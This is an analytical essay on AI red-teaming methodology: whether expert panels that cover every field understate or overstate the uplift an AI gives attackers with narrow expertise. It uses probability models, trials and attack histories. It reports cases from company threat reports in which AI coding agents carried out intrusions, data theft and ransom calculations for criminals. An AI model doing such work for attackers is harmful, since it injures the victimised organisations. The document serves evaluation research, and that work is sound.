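# Whether expert red teams can emulate attackers who lack cross-domain expertise

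## What is a red team asked to imitate, and what is uplift?

A red team is a group that plays the attacker to test a system or a defence. AI companies and governments use red teams to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Some harms would take skills from several fields, and the natural team for testing those is a panel with a leading specialist from each field. Such a panel already knows much of what the AI might have taught an attacker with narrower expertise, which may or may not spoil the test, depending on its purpose.

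*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the ideas behind red teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious settings. It finds the name in use in the US military as early as the 1960s, when a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team stood for the United States. The red team had to imitate the Soviet Union closely, because a move that no Soviet planner would have made, however brilliant, taught nothing about how it would behave.

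Computer security adopted the idea. A cyber red team starts from a model of an adversary and looks for weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, whereas penetration testers look for any weaknesses they can find. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call the emulation of adversaries the defining feature of red teaming, and they list its absence among the weaknesses of current AI red teaming. They mostly discuss attacks on AI systems rather than attacks carried out with AI's help, but the criticism applies to red teaming for both.

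When red teaming was applied to AI, the attacker became less clearly defined. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition also mentions harmful outputs and misuse, but it names no particular adversary whose means or knowledge the testers should match. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six early exercises, in which the testers were handpicked experts, crowds of volunteers or paid workers, and language models set to attack other models or themselves. The crowds were short of time and tended to return to areas where harmful output came easily, which could leave harder areas untested. Feffer and colleagues suggest that anyone planning an exercise ask, among other things, whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. Testers can have too few resources or too many, and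 the concern with expert panels is that they have too many.

### Three jobs that share a name

An AI red team may be looking for answers that the model should have refused or behaviour that its makers did not expect. It then succeeds if it finds such a failure, whether or not a real attacker would have found it the same way.

Or the team may be trying to show the worst that the model can help someone do, in which case the developer wants the most capable people it can get. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, advises developers who test their safeguards to assemble red teams "based on their ability to succeed at the determined task", with relevant expertise among the factors. IAPS (2024), a policy institute, had urged the agency to recommend simulating well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated adversaries. Such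 an exercise proves that a skilled group using the model can get as far as the team did.

The third job is to estimate how much the model adds to what a specified attacker could do, such as a student with two years of chemistry and very little money. This job is the closest of the three to military red teaming, because the team must imitate the attacker's limits as well as their aims.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, associates red-teaming exercises with testing safeguards and exploring new risks. It associates measuring the effect on human capability with controlled studies, which compare people who have the AI with people who lack it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) make a sharper distinction in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They argue that qualitative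 red teaming is good at finding failures and existence proofs, but by itself gives no stable basis for saying that a model systematically helps a population of non-experts.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely compare the results with what motivated people could have done using ordinary web search. Without that comparison, readers have to guess what the model adds.

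The NIST draft recommends that participants in uplift studies match the attacker's level of expertise. For red teams that test safeguards, it recommends comparing the team with the relevant attacker and giving the team more resources or an easier task if it falls short. This is sensible advice for finding the worst case, but the draft recommends no correction for a team that knows more than the attacker.

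### Uplift, baseline and absolute success

Uplift is the gain in an attacker's performance from having the AI, compared with the same attacker without it. To measure it one needs a baseline, which is what the same kind of team achieves with the internet and other public tools but without the AI under test. Absolute success is how well a team does with the AI, whatever it could have done without it. Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Call a red team with an expert in every necessary field a full panel, and suppose that out of 100 attempts at some task

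- a biologist working alone succeeds 10 times without the AI and 40 times with it;
- a full panel succeeds 70 times without the AI and 80 times with it.

With AI, the panel has twice as many successes as the biologist, but its uplift is 10 successes, compared with 30 for her. Someone who saw only the results with AI would find the panel's score more alarming, even though the AI helped the biologist much more.

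Researchers express the gain either as a difference, as here, or as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with the AI by performance without it, which gives the biologist an uplift of 4 and the panel an uplift of about 1.14. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same with the probability that a cyberattack succeeds. Ratios allow comparison between tasks scored on different scales, but they don't show the absolute size of the gain. Going from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 is a fivefold uplift, and so is going from 100 to 500. When the baseline is zero, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign that the model lets the person do something they could not do before.

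The choice matters most when the attackers have different baselines. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because their baseline is already high, yet a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because they have the staff and laboratories to build on it. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each level of expertise, which seems right because an average over biologists and full panels would describe neither group.

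The meaning of "uplift" is less settled than these definitions suggest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several uses. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, count any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses "uplift studies" only for studies of the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means a change between one version of a model and the next, with no comparison to people working without the AI. The word also implies improvement, but a trial may find that the AI made no difference or made people perform worse.

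Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, found that a model can give instruction of high absolute quality without confirmed material uplift. They recruited people with a little scientific training, had them write attack plans with or without an unreleased model, and asked experts to grade the plans without knowing which had used it. In all four CBRN fields, the model passed the study's bar for expert-level instruction, with between 19% and 69% of the rated material at that level. That quality alone would have made all four fields look worrying, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field. Confirmation required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale.

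Participants in the same study had to imitate an attacker's motives and budget, but their limited knowledge was real. Each received a fixed budget and a profile of about a page describing the attacker's life history and motives, then wrote the plan in the first person. Gupta and colleagues had set a minimum and a maximum level of relevant education for each field (except nuclear, which had no minimum) and checked every registrant against these limits.

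### A chain across three fields

NIST observes that harms to public safety often come at the end of "a chain of tasks", and that a model may help with only some of them. A harm chain is the sequence of steps, possibly in several fields, that must all succeed for a harm to occur. For example, a harm might require biological work, an intrusion into a computer system and a movement of money. If any of the three fails, the attempt fails, so the attempt cannot be more likely to succeed than its least likely step.

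Now suppose the attacker is a capable biologist who has never broken into a computer and has only a layperson's knowledge of finance. The AI may save her some time in biology. In the other two fields, it could do work for which she would otherwise need colleagues. It could also help her combine the three fields, which specialists would normally do by telling each other what they need to know. Her baseline for the whole chain is close to zero, however good her biology is. The NIST draft describes this problem in general terms, listing "interdisciplinary expertise gaps" among the technical barriers that a model may lower and noting that help from a model could reduce an attacker's need for collaborators.

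A full panel has no such gaps, because its intruder and financier will answer the biologist's questions whether or not the AI does. The concern about expert panels is strongest here, since the panel supplies, without the model, the help that the model would have given the attacker. If the organisers run a baseline without the AI, the panel does well and the measured uplift is small. If they run no baseline, they learn only that experts with an AI can do a great deal, not how much the AI contributed. Panel members could try to act as if they knew less, but people find it hard to set aside what they know.

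Experts may also overstate the uplift an AI would give someone else, because they are better at elicitation, or getting the best answer a model can give. They know what to ask for and can see when a reply is wrong. Suppose the model gives a confident but false answer about the intrusion step. The panel's intrusion specialist would reject it and ask again, but the biologist would build on it and fail. The panel's results would then reflect help that the biologist could not have got from the AI.

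Gupta and colleagues left experts out of their study partly because experts can already plan such attacks. Including them, they argue, would mix existing skill with help from the AI and inflate the measured effect. Existing skill does raise absolute success. But in a study with a proper baseline, the same skill is present on both sides of the comparison, and a high starting point leaves less room for a gain, so skill alone should shrink the measured uplift. Any inflation would have to come from something else, most plausibly from experts asking the AI better questions and checking its answers better.

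Both distortions can occur in one exercise. The panel may hide the AI's help with steps that the biologist could not have managed and exaggerate it where the answers need checking, and we can't infer from this which effect is larger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the AI attempts the task alone, which would help somewhat. If the AI does about as well alone as the panel does with it, the panel's skilled questioning probably contributed little. They also consider missing a real danger worse than raising a false alarm. On that view, understating the AI's help is worse than exaggerating it, though exaggeration also has a downside if it leads a developer to withhold something harmless.

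Current practice is not designed to catch either mistake in a chain that crosses fields, because developers write their danger thresholds one field at a time. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the CBRN threshold concerns a person who is not an expert in the subject, and the cyberattack threshold concerns a moderately skilled actor, with perhaps an undergraduate's understanding of the field. The biologist fits neither description, since she is an expert in biology but less than moderately skilled in cyberattacks.

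Studies with human participants follow the same divisions. Gupta and colleagues list eleven from 2023 to 2026, including their own. Nine deal wholly or mainly with biology, among them a RAND trial that used several types of team, and the other two cover the CBRN fields. (The list covers only CBRN work, so it would omit trials concerned only with cyberattacks.) Their own study comes closest to crossing these divisions, because one group of experts graded the science in each plan and another graded the operational side, such as the chance of escaping the security forces. The two sets of grades sometimes differed. In the chemical field, the model brought no measurable scientific gain, but the operational scores of plans revised with its help came close to the threshold. However, every plan stayed within one CBRN field, and the graders scored each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded,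 with a separate estimate for the whole plan.

None of the eleven studies combines biology, computer intrusion and finance in a single chain. As of early October 2026, no later study in the research literature appears to do so either, although a developer or a government could have run such a study without publishing it.

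## Do real attackers lack expertise across domains?

The biologist who cannot break into a computer is a hypothetical example, and a test built around her is worth running only if attackers like her exist. There is little evidence on whether they do, because few people have tried to cause mass harm with unconventional weapons, and investigators have seldom asked those people what they knew.

### A cult with money and scientists

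The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult also spent several years trying to make biological weapons, which appear to have harmed nobody. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the chemical and biological programmes, partly from interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row.

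Aum had far greater resources than most terrorist groups. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a cult with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

The cult was trying to grow bacteria, but its expert was a virologist. Danzig said at the launch of the study that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained person making a chemical weapon can follow a recipe. Bleek makes a similar point about tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to learn from a text. One of the cult's most damaging gaps in expertise was therefore within biology, between virology and bacteriology. An organiser who treated biology as a single domain and recruited a biologist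 to match the cult's expert could easily choose someone who knew more about the task than the virologist did.

Aum had gaps outside biology too. Its equipment for spreading the material worked badly, and its members misjudged the wind, so even a good bacteriologist might not have been enough. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that whichever step went wrong first, later steps would probably have failed too. A group can fail this way even when it is strong at some steps of the harm chain.

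It is harder to say how much of the failure came from ignorance. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest blame a lack of understanding of the bacterium and mention the concern that AI could close such gaps. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please the cult's founder, and police activity led the cult to shelve its weapons work more than once. A language model might have taught the virologist some bacteriology, but it probably would not have led his colleagues to report their failures honestly.

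The cult eventually worked around its weakness in biology by relying on chemistry, where it had the skills. Lone attackers make similar substitutions. Bleek mentions Anders Behring Breivik, whose manifesto recommended biological weapons. No evidence has emerged that he had any or could have made them, and he killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns. Because people who lack a skill may choose a method that doesn't need it, the rarity of attacks that cross several fields doesn't show that nobody wants to carry one out, and an attacker whose baseline skill is close to zero may never start.

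### How often plots succeed

Incident databases give a rough idea of how rare these attacks are. RAND has quoted a count from the Global Terrorism Database, in which 36 of 209,706 attacks were biological. That is about 0.017%, or roughly one in 5,800. (RAND printed 0.0001%, which is too low by a factor of more than 100.)

A second database, POICN, covers attempts by non-state actors to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gupta and colleagues drew on it to decide how likely to succeed an AI-assisted plan would have to look before they worried about it. They counted plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent:

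- Of 387 chemical plots, 214 (55%) led to actual use, and 11 (3%) caused 100 or more casualties.
- Of 89 biological plots, 23 (26%) led to use. None caused 100 casualties, though four caused 10 or more.
- Of 42 radiological plots, 3 (7%) led to use. None caused 100 casualties, and the worst caused 50.

The nuclear cases come from a different dataset, which lists 23 known thefts or diversions of the most dangerous kinds of nuclear material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of them.

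*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks and the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, several public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. The POICN count includes no such biological attack, which suggests that those who predicted one underestimated the difficulty.

These numbers fit the idea that most plotters lack something they need, but they don't show what is missing. A plot stopped halfway by an arrest looks the same in a table as one stopped by a failed experiment. Someone who set out to poison one person and succeeded would presumably count as a use without mass casualties, even though they may have had every skill the plan required. Evidence about skills has to come from individual cases.

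### Criminals who use AI

Attackers' expertise is easier to judge when they use AI, because the company that runs the model can often see what they asked it to do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Anthropic's coding agent to break into systems and steal data from at least 17 organisations, potentially all within a month. The agent also analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and the ransoms ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. One operator handled both the intrusion and the financial side of the extortion, which Anthropic compares to the work of a whole criminal team.

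The account doesn't establish that the operator needed the AI for either part of the operation, although the AI appears to have solved the biologist's problem for two of the three fields. Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, and the operator gave the AI written instructions on their preferred methods, so the AI may mainly have saved time.

Two other cases in the report give better evidence of missing skills. A ransomware seller based in the UK offered packages for $400 to $1,200 but appeared unable to write the encryption, or fix problems with it, without help. In the other case, North Korean workers obtained remote jobs at Western technology companies to earn money for the state. Such workers used to train for years at elite universities, but these ones apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without the AI. They still passed interviews and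 delivered work that satisfied their employers. This is a clearer example of help across domains than the extortion case, though a mundane one, because the AI made up for gaps in two quite different areas, programming and professional English.

Anthropic also describes a malware developer who knew a great deal about Windows internals but still relied heavily on the AI to write the code. Heavy use of a model is therefore weak evidence that an attacker lacks expertise, since attackers who could write a program themselves may ask for one to save time.

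Amazon's security researchers reported that a low-skilled, Russian-speaking attacker seeking money used AI to compromise more than 600 firewall devices in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attacker relied on basic security mistakes by the owners, did not exploit any flaw in the devices, and moved on to easier victims when defences were stronger. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, concluded that the advantage lay in efficiency and scale, "not in deeper technical skill". The AI let the attacker do far more of the easy work within a single domain. An attacker who needed every step of a difficult chain to succeed could not have moved on like this.

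Later cases suggest that AI is giving attackers deeper help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media outlets and think-tanks, using a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites. The activist also took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform. Another French-speaking operator, whom Anthropic links to the criminal collective ShinyHunters, harvested login credentials on a large scale while developing a shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

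That may be right, though the skills of the people involved remain uncertain. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group in the same report were undergraduates studying computing and communications, and one had already interned at a security company, so they had some training. The people in Anthropic's biological cases are even less like attackers with narrow expertise, because they are working scientists, and the company does not assert that they meant any harm. None of the cases above shows a biologist learning to break into computers or a hacker learning biology.

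Anthropic describes uplift as the extra harm that AI made possible, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The cases are good evidence of what attackers achieved with AI, but the uplift is an informed guess because nobody observed the same attackers working without the model.

### Attackers who already cover several fields

Some attackers, most obviously states, have little need for a model to supply the expertise they lack, because they can find people who have it. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The programme could combine their knowledge without any of them understanding the whole plan. Anthropic reports a more recent operation, apparently by Russian intelligence, that targeted more than 20 organisations. After breaking into a drone manufacturer,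 the operators spent several days working out how its vision system functioned, which requires engineering as well as intrusion skills.

The North Korean workers show that a state's employees can be much less capable than the state. Testers imitating one operative should not assume that person has the knowledge of an entire intelligence service. They also need to know whether the operative could ask a colleague for help.

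Criminals can divide up the work too. Some ShinyHunters affiliates have their own specialities, and other groups steal access to AI services and sell it through brokers. A person who can buy a service doesn't need to know how to provide it. The buyer must still find a competent seller and risk exposure, but attackers can sometimes do more than their own skills would suggest. Aum recruited scientists to get the expertise it lacked, but ended up with a virologist when it needed a bacteriologist.

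Insiders cover fewer fields, but deep knowledge of one can be enough when an attack takes few steps. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters alone. He had died before facing trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not settle where the material came from. If the department was right, the scientist's job had given him practice and access that Aum Shinrikyo could not obtain with millions of dollars.

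### What the records leave out

All these sources suffer from survivorship bias because they include only cases that were detected and recorded. Aum's biological programme was nearly missed. The authorities did not notice its first releases in 1990. Police took samples near a cult building in 1993 after neighbours complained, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. Even then, according to Bleek, Japanese investigators were more interested in the chemical programme because it had caused casualties. If the cult had given up before it turned to chemistry, its biological attempts might not appear in any database.

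Less ambitious failures are even easier to miss. The POICN figures also exclude people whose plans were too vague to show a real intent to acquire a weapon, such as someone who only had information about dangerous pathogens on a laptop. This rule is reasonable for a count of serious plots, but it removes some of the least skilled people and so raises the share of the remaining plots that led to use.

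Company reports have a different problem, detection bias. They probably include too few experts, because skilled attackers are harder to catch. Amazon learned so much about one attacker because the attacker had left attack plans and source code on a publicly accessible server, according to Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026). A more careful attacker would have revealed less. Anthropic similarly notes that in biology, openly stated malice often suggests that the user is not very sophisticated, since skilled users can make their requests look like ordinary research.

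The published cases also contain too few failures. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and a beginner who asked for help and got nowhere would rarely be notable. Anyone who read only these cases could easily overestimate how much the AI helps the typical user.

These biases make it impossible to say what share of attackers lack expertise across domains. The cases do show that some attackers have serious gaps and that others can fill theirs without AI. A full panel is a plausible stand-in for a state, but a poor one for a lone attacker or for a group like Aum, whose experts had the wrong training. The table roughly classifies attackers based on the few cases above.

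| Attacker | Domains covered without AI | Likely gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | One at most | Most of a chain that crosses domains | Breivik |
| Low-skilled criminal | Part of one | Harder tasks in the same domain, and all the others | Amazon's intruder |
| Criminal network | Intrusion, extortion and the sale of stolen data | Laboratory science | ShinyHunters affiliates |
| Group that recruits scientists | Several, unevenly | Particular specialisms and practical experience | Aum Shinrikyo |
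| Insider | One in depth, with access to materials | Other domains, if the chain needs them | The suspected sender of the 2001 letters |
| State | Potentially all | Few overall, though individual staff may have many | Biopreparat |

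## How could a panel that covers every domain hide what the AI adds?

A simple probability model shows how a panel that covers every domain can hide the AI's help. In the same model, under different assumptions, the panel gains more from the AI than a narrower attacker does. The probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real attack.

### A chain as a product of its steps

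*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work in which one bad step can spoil the whole product. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature. In the model, a worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's value that survives their task. Multiplying everyone's q together gives the share that survives the whole process. In this model, a restaurant can't make up for a mediocre chef by hiring a second mediocre chef.

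For a harm chain, q can stand for the probability that a team completes a step. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing a chain of three is

P = q₁ × q₂ × q₃

Now suppose the AI raises any step to at least some level, a. A step that the team would have completed with a probability below a rises to a, and the other steps stay as they were. The biologist from the earlier example might have a probability of 0.8 in biology and 0.1 each in computer intrusion and finance. If a is 0.5, then

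- the biologist goes from 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20;
- a full panel with 0.8 at every step stays at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

The AI gives the panel no uplift, although it made the biologist 25 times as likely to succeed. The panel still fails almost half the time, so it has plenty of room to improve. The AI adds nothing because it is worse at each step than the panel's specialist in that step.

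The problem gets more serious when a developer tests one model after another. Here is what happens to both teams as a rises:

| Level to which the AI raises weak steps (a) | Biologist | Full panel |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.008 | 0.512 |
| 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.512 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.512 |
| 0.7 | 0.392 | 0.512 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

A developer who tested only with panels would find no uplift in the first three models. The panel's results would start to change only when a passed 0.8, and by then the biologist working with the AI would already be as dangerous as the panel. The panel therefore fails to give early warning over most of the range where it would be useful.

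A team that lacks only the financier gains more in absolute terms than the biologist does. Its chance of success rises from 0.064 to 0.32, a gain of 0.256, compared with 0.192 for the biologist. A novice who starts at 0.1 in all three fields goes from 0.001 to 0.125, a gain of only 0.124. The ratios are in the opposite order, with 5 for the team, 25 for the biologist and 125 for the novice. In Kremer's model, too, improving one task is worth more when people do the other tasks well. Filling the last gap in a strong team therefore adds many more successes than filling one of several gaps.

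This also affects what researchers can learn by testing one field at a time. If the AI helped the biologist only with intrusion, she would go from 0.008 to 0.04, a gain of 0.032. Help with finance alone would add the same amount. The two gains sum to 0.064, but help with both fields adds 0.192, three times as much. Gans and Goldfarb reach a similar conclusion about ordinary work in *O-Ring Automation*. When the qualities of tasks multiply, automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so an analysis that considers tasks one by one is incomplete.

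Gupta and colleagues assigned each recruit to the one CBRN field that suited their knowledge, which makes sense for a study of those fields. But adding up the absolute gains from several such studies would underestimate the AI's effect on a chain that crosses fields. Multiplying the ratios would work better (5 × 5 gives the correct 25 here) if the steps are independent and the studies used the same kind of attacker.

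The panel's result of zero is correct for panels, but applying it to the biologist is an error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state the effect of a particular AI system on a particular outcome "for [population] compared with [counterfactual]". This wording would make the error harder to make, because anyone who had to write "for teams with an expert in every field" would at least notice the restriction.

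### When outsiders cannot check the answers

So far we have assumed that the AI helps everyone who is weak at a step, whether or not they can tell a good answer from a bad one. That probably overstates how much it helps the biologist. Experts may get more from the same model because they are better at eliciting what it knows, which novices often fail to do.

Suppose instead that the AI raises the biologist to only 0.2 in each of the two fields she doesn't know, and raises each expert on the panel from 0.8 to 0.9.

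| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 4 |
| Full panel | 0.512 | 0.729 | 0.217 | 1.4 |

The panel's gain is about nine times the biologist's when measured as a difference, but smaller than the biologist's when measured as a ratio. Two evaluators with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the panel exaggerates the AI's help or hides it.

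The ratio has a limit that makes the AI's effect on a panel look small. A team that already succeeds with probability 0.512 cannot have a ratio above 1.95, even if the AI makes it infallible, because no probability exceeds 1. The biologist's ratio could go as high as 125. A low ratio from a panel is therefore poor evidence that the AI is weak. The difference is also limited, but less severely, since the panel could still gain up to 0.488.

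The difference is more useful for estimating harm because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. If one panel and 100 biologists each made one attempt, the AI would add about 0.2 successes for the panel and 2.4 for the biologists. With these numbers, the biologists account for more of the added harm whenever they outnumber panels by more than about nine to one. The harm therefore depends as much on the mix of attackers as on the uplift for each kind, and the historical record is too sparse to establish that mix.

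Low baselines also make the AI's effect harder to detect. By a standard calculation, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level would need roughly 530 biologists in each group to detect the rise from 0.008 to 0.032, but only about 75 panels in each group to detect the rise from 0.512 to 0.729. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to take part and ended up with 527 usable teams, spread over four fields and three experimental groups, or about 44 teams per group in each field. They graded plans on a scale, which requires fewer participants than counting rare successes. A small study of biologists that only counted completed chains could easily report no effect even if the AI had quadrupled their chances of success.

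Scoring each step separately helps show what the AI adds. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording the mistakes people make and whether they finish on time at each stage of a protocol, instead of only whether they succeed at the end. Detecting the biologist's improvement in intrusion alone, from 0.1 to 0.2, would take about 200 people in each group. The same records would be less useful with a full panel, because the biologist never attempts the intrusion, so the organisers get no data on how an outsider would have done it.

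An AI can also make people worse at a step, which the assumption of "at least a" rules out. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, run with Boston Consulting Group, in which AI improved performance on some tasks and harmed it on others that seemed similarly difficult. MIT Sloan reports that on a task outside the model's abilities, performance fell by 13 percentage points among people who had the AI and by 24 points among those who also received an overview. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, said that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI's advice.

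If every member of the illustrative panel lost 13 points in this way, the panel's success would fall from 0.512 to about 0.30, and its uplift would be negative. Professional skill alone doesn't guarantee that people will check the AI's answers, so assuming 0.9 for experts is no safer than assuming the lower figure for outsiders.

### Dependent steps and ceilings

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent, or if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Gupta and colleagues' graders scored steps the second way. In a real attempt, one cause can affect several steps. An arrest ends all of them, and an AI that has misunderstood the plan may give bad advice on both intrusion and finance.

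In the first example, the AI raises the biologist's chance of success at each weak step from 0.1 to 0.5. If steps tend to succeed or fail together as much as possible, the whole chain is as likely to succeed as its weakest step, so the AI raises her chance of completing it from 0.1 to 0.5. If the failures are spread over different attempts as much as possible, every attempt fails at some step, and she never succeeds with or without the AI. Her scores on the individual steps with the AI are therefore compatible with any chance from 0 to 0.5 of completing the chain. Only a test of the complete chain, or scores that take the earlier steps into account, can narrow this range.

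The panel's chance of success could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, but its uplift is zero across that range as long as the AI changes neither the individual steps nor how they depend on each other. The panel would therefore miss the biologist's gain whether or not the steps are independent, though the size of that gain depends heavily on the assumption that they are.

Repeated attempts change the probabilities too. Kremer considers a version of his model in which workers do the tasks in sequence and can spot a defective item before anyone wastes more work on it. Similarly, an attacker who can recognise a failed step may be able to repeat it. With three independent tries at each step, the panel's probability of success is 0.976 without any AI, while the biologist's is 0.073 without the AI and 0.76 with it. But retrying helps only those who can tell that a step has failed, and outside biology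 the biologist may not know until much later.

At 0.976, the panel is so close to the maximum that even a perfect AI could add very little. This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when people score too high for an improvement to show up. A ceiling effect can also arise when participants still have room to improve but the scoring stops too soon, so that good and excellent work receive the same mark.

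The scoring was at fault in a field experiment on ways of training people to work with AI, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). On one task, 68% of participants received the full 20 points, and the main analysis found no significant effect of the training (p = 0.223). A cruder exploratory analysis that treated the outcome as yes or no suggested an effect, with roughly doubled odds (p = 0.022). Part of the trouble was that a language model did the grading, giving an average of 17.3 points where human graders gave 11.8.

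Red-team scores are especially likely to hide what the AI adds when the team is an expert panel. If the top mark means "a workable plan", the panel may earn it with or without the AI, even if the AI made the plan much better. A harder task or a finer scale can reveal that improvement, but neither will reveal help that the panel didn't need because its members already had the expertise.

### Pairs and lone workers at Procter & Gamble

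The closest experimental test of the model comes from product development. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024 and released the results as a working paper. *Organization Science* has since published a revised version, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, with data on 791 professionals.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, the two fields the task needed, so it was a small full panel. Someone working alone corresponded to the biologist. Everyone spent a day online developing an idea for a real problem in their own business unit. Those assigned the AI had an hour's training first. Experts then graded the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing which setup had produced them.

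The table shows average quality in standard deviations, measured from the average of people who worked alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| In a pair | 0.245 | 0.392 | 0.147 |

The first version of the model predicts this pattern. A lone worker gained more than twice as much from the AI as a pair did, and with it did about as well as a pair without it. Someone who tested only pairs would have found a statistically insignificant gain of 0.147 (p = 0.242) and might have concluded that the AI did little.

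The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not test whether the two gains differed from each other. The difference could be due to chance even though only one gain was statistically significant. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a difference of 0.226 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.16 (p ≈ 0.17). If the AI helped pairs and lone workers equally, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval for the pairs' gain runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.39, so it includes both no gain and a gain as large as the lone workers'.

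The researchers suggest that about 40% of the lone worker's gain came from help that would also benefit a pair, and that the other 60% came from the AI doing some of what a colleague would have done. They call this split "indicative rather than causal", partly because pairs and individuals use AI differently. If the split is about right, a test that included only pairs would have missed more than half of the lone worker's gain.

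A different measure of success reverses the result. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also counted how many ideas ranked in the top tenth of all submissions. The AI raised that share from 5.8% to about 7.7% among lone workers, and from about 9.5% to 15% among pairs. The pairs' gain is larger in both absolute and relative terms, though neither gain is statistically significant by itself. If a harm requires an exceptional plan rather than a decent one, the average may be the wrong measure, and a panel may get more from the AI than a lone attacker does.

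The trial also tested whether the AI helped people think beyond their own field. Evaluators rated how technical each idea was, from 1 to 7. Without AI, lone researchers tended to propose technical ideas and lone commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' ideas covered a similar range. The more technical ideas were no better or worse than the commercial ones, so the wider range did not seem to lower quality. This is the trial's closest evidence that an AI can supply the perspective of an absent colleague.

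Pairs without AI produced ideas that clustered towards the technical or the commercial end, probably because one member dominated, while the ideas from pairs with AI were spread more evenly. This is awkward for the simple model, which assumes that a panel automatically benefits from everyone's knowledge. An expert whom nobody listens to adds less than 0.8 to the chain, so an AI that helps a panel use all its members could produce real uplift.

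The comparison with attacks breaks down in several places:

- A product idea with a weak commercial side loses marks, but it doesn't fail completely. The scores therefore tell us nothing about whether abilities multiply as they do in a harm chain.
- Nobody had to carry out the ideas. The AI raised the ratings for novelty and business potential, but the groups did not differ significantly in feasibility, which is the quality an attacker would care about most.
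- The lone workers weren't far from the other field. They had spent an average of about 12 years at the company, and a researcher who develops razors there presumably learns something about selling them. A biologist may have had no contact with computer intrusion at all.

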